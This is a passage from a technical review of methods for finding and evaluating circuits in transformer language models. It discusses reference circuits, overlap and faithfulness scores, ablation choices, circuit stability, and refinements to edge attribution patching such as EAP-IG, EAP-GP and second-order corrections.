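In IOI, for example, two of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' manual reference circuit, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered these two heads when it used the logit difference, and that with KL divergence it recovered them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads outside the reference. The nine-head ACDC circuit is sufficient for the task, and only a comparison with the reference shows that it lacks 17 heads, including both negative name movers.

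Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which take over copying the name only if the usual heads stop working. A test that keeps the usual heads intact gives little reason to include the backups. A full account of the model should probably mention them, since they explain why removing the usual heads does less damage than expected.

Wang and colleagues tested completeness without a reference by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. Their circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Hanna and colleagues point out that such tests take a lot of computation and that it is unclear which components to remove.

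### Reference circuits that people found by hand

Using overlap in this way requires a reliable reference, and the manual circuits have known gaps. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs when they traced the IOI circuit. In preliminary tests, the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The later MLPs therefore matter as a group, but they left the role of these MLPs to future work.

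Researchers have handled this gap in different ways. Conmy and colleagues added every connection between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, inputs and outputs, which is one reason their version has 1,041 edges. They also connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever Wang and colleagues had drawn an arrow between the groups. Hanna and colleagues ignored MLPs when they measured overlap on IOI, as did Bhaskar and colleagues. An overlap score for "the IOI circuit" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

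The Greater-Than reference also omits some of the manual circuit's connections. The manual circuit includes all early connections to the queries of some middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the circuit's edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLPs.

The references were also tested to see how well they perform. The table includes the Docstring task, in which a small attention-only model must name the next variable in a Python function's documentation.

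| Reference | Edges | Metric | Full model | Reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | probability difference | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Docstring | 37 | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 |

The Docstring reference circuit assigns higher logits to wrong variable names than to the correct one. Conmy and colleagues had assembled it from connections that its discoverers thought were important but had no software to test. ACDC recovered this reference with an AUC of 0.98, its best result on any of the language tasks, even though the reference does not do the task. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 edges has a logit difference of 0.58, close to the model's, but its IoU with the reference cannot exceed 0.14 because the reference has only 37 edges.

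Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Bhaskar and colleagues add that people find manual circuits by removing one component at a time, which overlooks interactions between components. Syed and colleagues note that nobody can measure recovery on a task that people have not yet worked out.

Even a good reference circuit may be only one of many. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, so the correct next token is D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted three circuits under each condition. The circuits differed in structure between conditions and between repeated extractions under the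 same condition.

The differences between the circuits for different frequency ranges did not seem to matter. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one range also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

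Their results concern ACDC and simple tasks, so circuits from path-averaged scores may vary less. Still, these results and the differences between Edge Pruning's random seeds both show that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of an error or a different mechanism.

### Models with known circuits

Overlap is easier to interpret when researchers know the circuit because they built it into the model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers of this kind. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from Tracr, which translates a short program into transformer weights. Tracr's own models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained networks with more realistic weights to follow the same circuits. The remaining model implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

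During training, the program swaps an activation in the original circuit for its value on another input and makes the same swap in the matching part of the new network. It rewards the new network for giving the same output as the original circuit. It also swaps activations outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the results.

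Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 of the models by edge AUC. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and the mask-learning methods, but not significantly better than EAP-IG with ten points. Their conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks is too strong, because a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference. The gap between EAP-IG and plain EAP is still useful evidence for path averaging, since it does not depend on a circuit that people may have misjudged.

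The gap may be larger than it would be in an ordinary language model. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every intervention gave the right result. Small gradients on the clean run hurt EAP most. The networks are also tiny, and each does only one task.

Gupta and colleagues accept that the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate either. Replacing an activation outside the circuit with its average had no effect on the output, but replacing it with zero did. Components outside the circuit may contribute a constant amount, which an average preserves and a zero removes. However, Gupta and colleagues also note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

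Even when the true circuit is known, the result still depends on the test's settings. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a Tracr model that reverses lists and has a circuit of 15 edges. ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but its AUC was 0.20, much worse than chance, when they were activations from corrupted inputs.

### Weighting edges by importance

Hanna and colleagues suggest replacing plain overlap with a measure that gives important edges more weight, such as a weighted graph edit distance. This distance adds up the changes needed to turn one circuit into another, and adding or removing important edges counts for more. Other researchers would need a published circuit's edge scores to use such a measure, so Hanna and colleagues encourage authors to report them.

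Weighting helps, but the ten-edge example shows it does not solve the problem. Weighted recall is the total effect of the reference edges a method found, divided by the total effect of all reference edges, which is 3.1 in this example.

| Found circuit | Recall | Weighted recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| all edges except A → D | 90% | 97% | 0.90 |
| all edges except embeddings → MLP 0 | 90% | 68% | 0 |
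| only embeddings → MLP 0 → A → logits | 30% | 55% | 0.30 |

Weighting now separates the two nine-edge circuits, but the circuit that fails completely still scores higher than the three-edge circuit that partly works. Weighted recall adds up the edges' effects as if they were independent, even though an edge late in a route contributes nothing if the route is broken earlier. A better measure would have to account for whole routes.

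*MINAR* (2026), a study of networks trained to run graph algorithms, uses a weighted IoU and finds the expected similarity between circuits for related algorithms, such as Dijkstra's and Prim's. However, it weights each edge by the size of its model weight, not by its importance to the task, and an edge with a large weight can carry no relevant information. The comparison also does not test whether circuits with high weighted overlap work on each other's tasks.

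Nobody appears to have published that check for importance weights. In a poster on their study, Hanna and colleagues leave open which measure, if any, best captures how similar two circuits are. The nine circuits from their cross-task study already have edge scores, so a researcher could calculate weighted recall for every pair and see whether it predicts transfer better than plain recall.

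## How far a faithfulness score can be trusted

Faithfulness is a better test of a circuit than overlap, and Hanna and colleagues argue that it justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model. But the score depends partly on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network, so the same IOI circuit can score 87% or about 150%. Two circuits with equal scores can also have almost no edges in common.

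### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and counterfactual ablation (or resample ablation) uses its activation on another prompt. The faithfulness formula in the first section uses counterfactual ablation with activations from the corrupted prompt.

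Suppose a head outputs 3 on every subject–verb agreement prompt, plus 2 if the subject is plural or minus 2 if it is singular. On a plural prompt, its output is 5. Zero ablation changes this to 0, mean ablation to 3 and counterfactual ablation to 1. Zero ablation removes the head's entire output, including a constant that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the information about number. Counterfactual ablation also keeps the constant, but it replaces the plural signal with the singular one.

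These differences can determine whether a circuit passes a faithfulness test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With counterfactual ablation the circuit's accuracy was 0%, far below its accuracy with mean ablation. The counterfactual prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated components promoted a wrong answer. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33%, which is chance.

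The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over IOI prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, because all of those prompts share it, while averaging over ordinary web text loses it. Ablating with the web-text average therefore has about the same effect as zero ablation.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test: what replacement value to use, how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination.

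*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* mainly examines the manual IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that this circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They used mean ablation on whole heads and distinguished between token positions. The table shows what happens when one part of that test changes. The figures for edges and for the number of prompts come from a forum post about the paper.

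| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of heads | rises to nearly 150% |
| counterfactual instead of mean ablation | falls, though not significantly for edges |
| ablate at every token position | falls |
| calculate the averages from more prompts | rises; about four prompts reproduce the 87% |
| average the percentages of individual prompts | rises substantially |

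Some combinations give scores below zero. The choice between ablating heads and ablating edges matters especially because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, so their test included edges that are not in the circuit. When those edges are ablated too, the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does.

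The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 111%, but the average of the two ratios (75% and 400%) is 238%. The average of ratios is a poor summary because it can be dominated by a prompt on which the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, though Miller and colleagues consider it more natural. Such prompts probably account for most of the individual scores above 10,000%.

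Even without these outliers, scores vary widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while doing better than it on some prompts and worse on others. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three manual circuits differ most from the full model. The IOI and Docstring circuits failed even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

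The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. One Tracr model calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Counterfactual ablation leaves the information intact, so the circuit can omit it. Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithms with counterfactual values but judged the resulting circuits against a reference based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues used counterfactual values for both the algorithms and the reference, and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate edges, all three algorithms recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly. One of these was the list-reversing model on which ACDC had scored worse than chance.

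Hanna and colleagues ablate edges using counterfactual values, so the 0.6 that EAP-IG reaches on IOI is not comparable with the manual circuit's 87%. Their comparison of EAP-IG with EAP is fair because both are tested the same way. But it shows only that EAP-IG's circuits better preserve the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit can preserve that difference and still omit components that behave the same way on both prompts.

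### How much circuits change with the data

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats an edge's score as an estimate of its average effect over all possible prompts for a task. It measures variation between prompts by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

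In GPT-2 small, the coefficient of variation was about 0.5 for exact patching effects and often above 1 for EAP scores. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, and a perfect approximation would not remove it. Méloux and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the approximation, but underestimation also seems to contribute. EAP's standard deviations were generally smaller than those of the exact effects, and its coefficients were higher because its means were smaller by an even larger factor.

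An average over enough prompts can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. With 100 independent prompts and a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard error is 10% of the mean. This is small enough to separate strong edges from weak ones, but not to order edges with similar scores. Edges near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

Méloux and colleagues measured this effect for EAP-IG. They extracted circuits from 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts, from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average IoU between pairs of circuits. They did not paraphrase the SVA prompts.

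| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
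| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The low bootstrap values are hard to interpret. Bootstrapping imitates drawing new data, so the first two columns should be similar for datasets of the same size. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some other difference between the two experiments, such as dataset size, probably explains part of the gap.

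Many of the circuits are also tiny. In a related comparison, EAP-IG's circuit for IOI in the Instruct model has seven edges, so replacing two of them lowers IoU to 0.56. The perfect score for SVA in GPT-2 small is not very informative either, since that circuit appears to consist of a single edge.

Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the data. For Greater-Than in the Instruct model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in scoring method, ablation, or how they combined scores across prompts. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts. One of these six had an IoU of only 0.09 with the reference circuit, the most typical of the seven, so similar performance is weak evidence that two circuits describe the same mechanism.

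Some edges recur across the 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which seems essential for subject-verb agreement (SVA), appeared in 55%.

These results don't establish whether path averaging is more stable than plain EAP. The bootstrap results cover only EAP-IG, and when Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once, no method consistently gave less variable circuits than the others. Averaging along a path could reduce errors that depend on the exact position of the clean input, but it cannot remove real differences between prompts. Bootstrapping both methods on the same prompts, with circuits of equal size, would test this directly.

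### Circuits that serve several tasks

A faithful and stable circuit may still not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this specificity in two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3 4B, on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenging ARC science questions.

Each prompt's circuit was the 10% of components with the highest scores, and a task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Consistency was the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covered. Specificity was the fall in accuracy on a task when its own circuit was set to zero, minus the average fall on that task when each of the other five tasks' circuits was set to zero instead. A specificity near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts accuracy about as much as removing another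 task's circuit.

They repeated the experiment with individual neurons, and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

| Components and method | Median consistency | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
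| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied greatly between prompts, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like them.

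The two scoring methods agreed poorly on which components matter. Their circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLPs.

The result for heads and MLPs does not mean that the model solves every task in the same way. Zeroing several MLPs may damage the model so badly that accuracy falls as low as it can whichever task's circuit the researcher removes, which would hide real differences. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, but it could have the same problem. They also removed nodes instead of edges, and Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks can share nodes but connect them differently.

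### Faithful circuits that are incomplete

If either of two heads can produce the right answer, as in the earlier OR gate, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. It reproduces the behaviour but leaves out half of the mechanism. The model would still perform the task with that circuit disabled.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify the edges entering a node as parts of AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, the edges' separate contributions add up. They show that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Searching for the smallest faithful circuit therefore favors discarding the other OR edges, which serve as backups.

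To address this, Chen and colleagues search for edges in both directions, by corrupting components in a clean run and by restoring them in a corrupted run. An edge that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both cases belongs to an ADDER gate. These labels depend on the cut-off for keeping edges. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will get the wrong label, so they keep about the same number of edges from each search.

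In tests on three tasks in GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing circuits of equal size found by the ordinary search. The combined search's circuits were therefore more complete, and about as faithful. EAP benefited most, as expected, because it gives both inputs of an OR gate a score of zero.

For EAP, the combined search uses the same gradients as the two-ended average. EAP-IG also gives redundant components partial credit, so it should miss fewer of them than EAP does. Chen and colleagues did not test EAP-IG. Its higher faithfulness scores cannot confirm this prediction, because including a second backup in the circuit does not raise the score.

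### Ablated effects that cancel

A circuit can also score well because the effects of the components it omits cancel. In the earlier three-head example, a one-head circuit is fully faithful because the two omitted heads change the logit difference by 2 and −2. Ablating only the first would lower the full model's logit difference from 3 to 1, and ablating only the second would raise it to 5. Ablating both leaves it at 3, so the faithfulness score doesn't reflect either large effect.

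A method that searches for a high score can exploit such cancellations. The forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. It uses a pruning method by Gao and colleagues (2025) that learns which nodes to keep. The experimenter tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model does not do, using a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

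Even on real tasks, some nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. In the circuit, one node tracked the gender of the first name, which it did not do in the full model. Another circuit lacked the attention pattern that the model uses to find the name. It still worked because it kept only nodes that respond strongly to names, so attending equally to every word was enough.

The clearest failure came from a simplified IOI task whose training prompts always named two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun from either name. The experimenter pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender, although the full model assigned the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

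Layer normalisation contributed to the high scores. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges what remains, including any small push towards the right answer. With the scaling fixed at its value in the full model, circuits needed many more nodes to perform equally well. Fixing the scaling improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

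One commenter on the post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. In the three-head example, this would expose both hidden effects. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break a good circuit by exploiting random noise.

Path-averaged scores are less prone to this kind of error, because they rank edges without searching for a set that gives the right output. But the risk returns if a researcher tries many methods, circuit sizes and ablations and reports only the best result.

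### Stronger tests

Better reporting would solve some of these problems. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as the researcher describes it, so a circuit defined by its edges is tested by ablating edges. Whether to use mean or counterfactual ablation is less clear, so it is sensible to report scores for both, along with their spread across prompts. A large difference between the mean-ablation and counterfactual-ablation scores would show that the claim depends on what counts as part of the task.

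Bootstrapping, which Nikankin and colleagues use to select edges, can also show how stable a finished circuit is. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average IoU across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. In their table, only the single-edge SVA circuit meets this threshold. A fixed threshold is too crude because IoU depends on circuit size. Reporting how often each edge appears across the samples would be more useful.

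Completeness tests check for missing components, while minimality tests check for unnecessary ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes testing related criteria statistically, without searching through possible circuits. But minimality depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* notes that a circuit can fail the minimality test when its parts are whole nodes but pass when the parts are smaller. For example, a node seems unnecessary if its effects through two outgoing edges cancel, but removing either edge alone would change the output.

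*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of stability. Its procedure deletes each prompt with probability p, runs a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes an edge that appears in more than a proportion τ of the resulting circuits, such as 95%, with an allowance for sampling error. It rejects an edge that is absent equally often. It abstains on all other edges and leaves them out of the final circuit too.

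The guarantee covers any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The chance that random deletion removes all r affected prompts is p^r, and in that case the method sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore alter the probability of selecting an edge by at most 1 − p^r. For an edge above τ to keep a majority, τ − (1 − p^r) must be at least one half, which gives

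$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the prompts protects against one change, and deleting 99% protects against 59. Deleting 99% of 1,000 prompts, however, leaves only about ten for each run. The guarantee also keeps an edge's probability only above one half, not above τ, so an included edge could still become an abstention.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. The certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Storing intermediate results kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of one ordinary run. However, they chose the best values of p and τ for each task, which favours their method. Accuracy also measures only whether the circuit gets the answer right, so a circuit can reach 100% while preferring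 the right answer much less strongly than the full model does.

The guarantee does not cover other kinds of ablation, and a stable circuit can still be wrong. If EAP scores a saturated edge near zero on every prompt, certification will consistently leave that edge out.

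## Other corrections compared with path averaging

EAP-IG corrects the first-order score by averaging ordinary gradients along a straight path. Other methods bend the path, add a curvature term, change how gradients pass backwards through the network, or measure some effects exactly. Some are designed to match the patching effect of a single component, and others to find a more faithful circuit.

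### Bending the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge on IOI and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method uses the model's own gradients to choose a different path. Let G(γ) be the model's output when node u has activation γ. The path starts at the clean activation z_u, and each step brings the output closer to what it would be with the corrupted activation z'_u:

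$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(z'_u)\rVert^2.$$

The edge score then has the usual form, with the gradients taken at the k points of the new path:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_v L(\gamma_j).$$

A gradient near zero is not in itself an error. For the saturated component M(a) = min(a, 1), averaging the gradient over the whole straight path from 2 to 0 gives the exact effect of −1, whereas leaving the flat half out of the average would give −2. Flat regions cause errors only when too few points sample the steep part.

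The formula also lacks the sum property because, like EAP-IG beyond the embeddings, it multiplies the average gradient by the activation's whole change. The update does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation either. Every step has a length of 1, so five steps cover a distance of at most 5. Because EAP-GP lacks both guarantees, the argument for using it depends on its results.

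Zhang and colleagues tested it with five steps on the six tasks from Hanna and colleagues. The table gives faithfulness in GPT-2 small for circuits with 1% and 2.5% of the edges.

| Task | EAP, 1% | EAP-IG, 1% | EAP-GP, 1% | EAP, 2.5% | EAP-IG, 2.5% | EAP-GP, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| SVA | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gender-Bias | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
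| Capital–Country | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Greater-Than | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

EAP-GP was more faithful than EAP-IG in 34 of 42 comparisons, across seven circuit sizes per task. The IOI result is the most interesting because EAP-GP reaches a faithfulness of 0.8 without patching every edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6 on this task, while exact patching passed 0.8.

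EAP-GP's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. On Greater-Than, it trails EAP-IG at four of the seven circuit sizes, by about half a percentage point each. (Another table in the same paper shows EAP-GP ahead on this task at 2.5% of the edges, with different scores for both methods.) In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's lead on IOI is at most 2.6 points, although it still leads by 14 points on Hypernymy for the smallest circuits.

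EAP-GP is slow because each point on the path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so each step needs an extra forward and backward pass, according to Zhang and colleagues. On IOI, scoring took 12.6 seconds for EAP, 49.7 for EAP-IG and 232.5 for EAP-GP. The extra pass would only double the time, so it does not fully explain why EAP-GP took 4.7 times as long as EAP-IG. Giving EAP-IG the same compute would probably not close the gap in faithfulness, since Hanna and colleagues found little benefit from using more than three points. Extra steps don't reliably help EAP-GP either. Four or five were enough on IOI and Gender-Bias, and more sometimes made the circuits worse.

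### Adding a curvature term

Zhang and Wang correct the first-order score by adding the quadratic term of its error:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{2nd}} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The Hessian H is too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result, which gives Hδ with one extra backward pass. In GPT-2 small, the corrected scores take 2.8 times as long to compute as uncorrected ones.

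A large patch can take the activation so far that the quadratic estimate fails too. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\Big], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

Each step has an error of at most L₃‖δ/K‖³/6 by the earlier bound on the remainder. The K errors add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

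In the earlier example, the attention weight's true fall is 0.88. One second-order step raises the estimated fall from 0.02 to only 0.10, while five steps, using ten backward passes, give 0.92. Averaging ordinary gradients over ten points, including the clean end, also takes ten backward passes and gives 0.83. The last two estimates are each about 5% off, in opposite directions.

The 1/K² bound is better than the 1/K error of the one-sided sum in EAP-IG, but achieving it doesn't require curvature. If each gradient comes from the middle of its step instead of the end, a plain average has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²). This is a quarter of the second-order bound, and the average needs half as many backward passes. For M(a) = a³, with a going from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1. One second-order step takes two backward passes and gives 0, because the slope and the curvature are both zero at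 a = 0. Averaging two midpoint gradients takes the same number of passes and gives 0.94.

### A warning score for unreliable estimates

The quadratic term can also indicate which first-order scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A value near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Head L4H11 has a score of 1.32, and attribution patching underestimates its effect on IOI by a factor of 4.4. In the attention example, the score is about 4, a clear warning even though a single correction recovers little of the effect.

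In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 catches 89% of the components with errors above 50%. But 40% of all components exceed the threshold, and only 36% of those have errors that large.

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components and report that this can keep 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score contains the same Hessian product as the correction, so computing the score for every component already includes the computation needed to correct them all. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

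### Accuracy at equal cost

Zhang and Wang compare five second-order steps with ten-point isolated paths, which take the same number of backward passes per head. They measure the error on the five heads with the largest true effects. The methods are statistically tied in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the second-order method has lower error in the other two. Both differences are small: 2.97% against 3.30% on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 2.94% against 3.16% on IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second has a p-value of 0.041, which is weak evidence among nine tests.

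A single second-order step is less reliable. On IOI, it lowers the error from 18% to 12% in GPT-2 small but raises it from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, where the patches are unusually large. Five steps lower the Pythia-410M error to 18%.

The unexplained error of isolated paths on IOI in Pythia-410M is part of a pattern. In theory, isolated paths converge to the exact patching effect, but their error is between 17% and 64% on six of the nine combinations. On most of these six, the second-order method has almost the same error as isolated paths, such as 40.7% and 40.6% for factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Two different approximations are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so both may be accurate estimates of something other than the effect that Zhang and Wang measured by patching.

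Zhang and Wang don't explain the discrepancy. Moving several heads at once would cause it, as would interpolating token positions other than the ones patched. Until someone finds the reason, these results are a poor basis for ranking the two methods.

The description of the second-order calculation raises a related problem. Zhang and Wang write that one Hessian product serves all components simultaneously, which is what makes the method affordable in an 8-billion-parameter model. But this changes the correction for component i to

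$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes half of its interaction with every other component. For a metric with constant curvature, adding this term to the first-order score gives exactly the joint-path score. The affordable version would then estimate much the same quantity as a joint path, not the effect of patching one component. A version without interactions needs a separate Hessian product for each component, which costs more than patching the component.

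### Second-order scores on the MIB benchmark

Zhang and Wang also test circuits built from second-order edge scores. The table compares one and five second-order steps with the version of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs. Zhang and Wang mistakenly credit EAP-IG to Syed and colleagues instead of Hanna and colleagues.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: one step | CPR: five steps | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: one step | CMD: five steps |
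|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
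| Average | 1.85 | 1.59 | 1.90 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

With five steps, the correction beats EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six combinations of task and model. The exception is IOI in Gemma-2 2B, where EAP-IG's CPR is so much higher that it nearly cancels the other CPR gains in the average. CMD improves more consistently, although plain averaging had improved it little. With a single step, the correction's average CPR is lower than EAP-IG's.

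The program has to calculate these scores separately for each edge. With five steps, each edge takes five forward and ten backward passes, roughly 25 times the compute of patching it exactly. The 4.5 seconds that Zhang and Wang report for scoring all of GPT-2 small's edges on 100 examples must therefore be for a batched calculation, not for the scores in the table.

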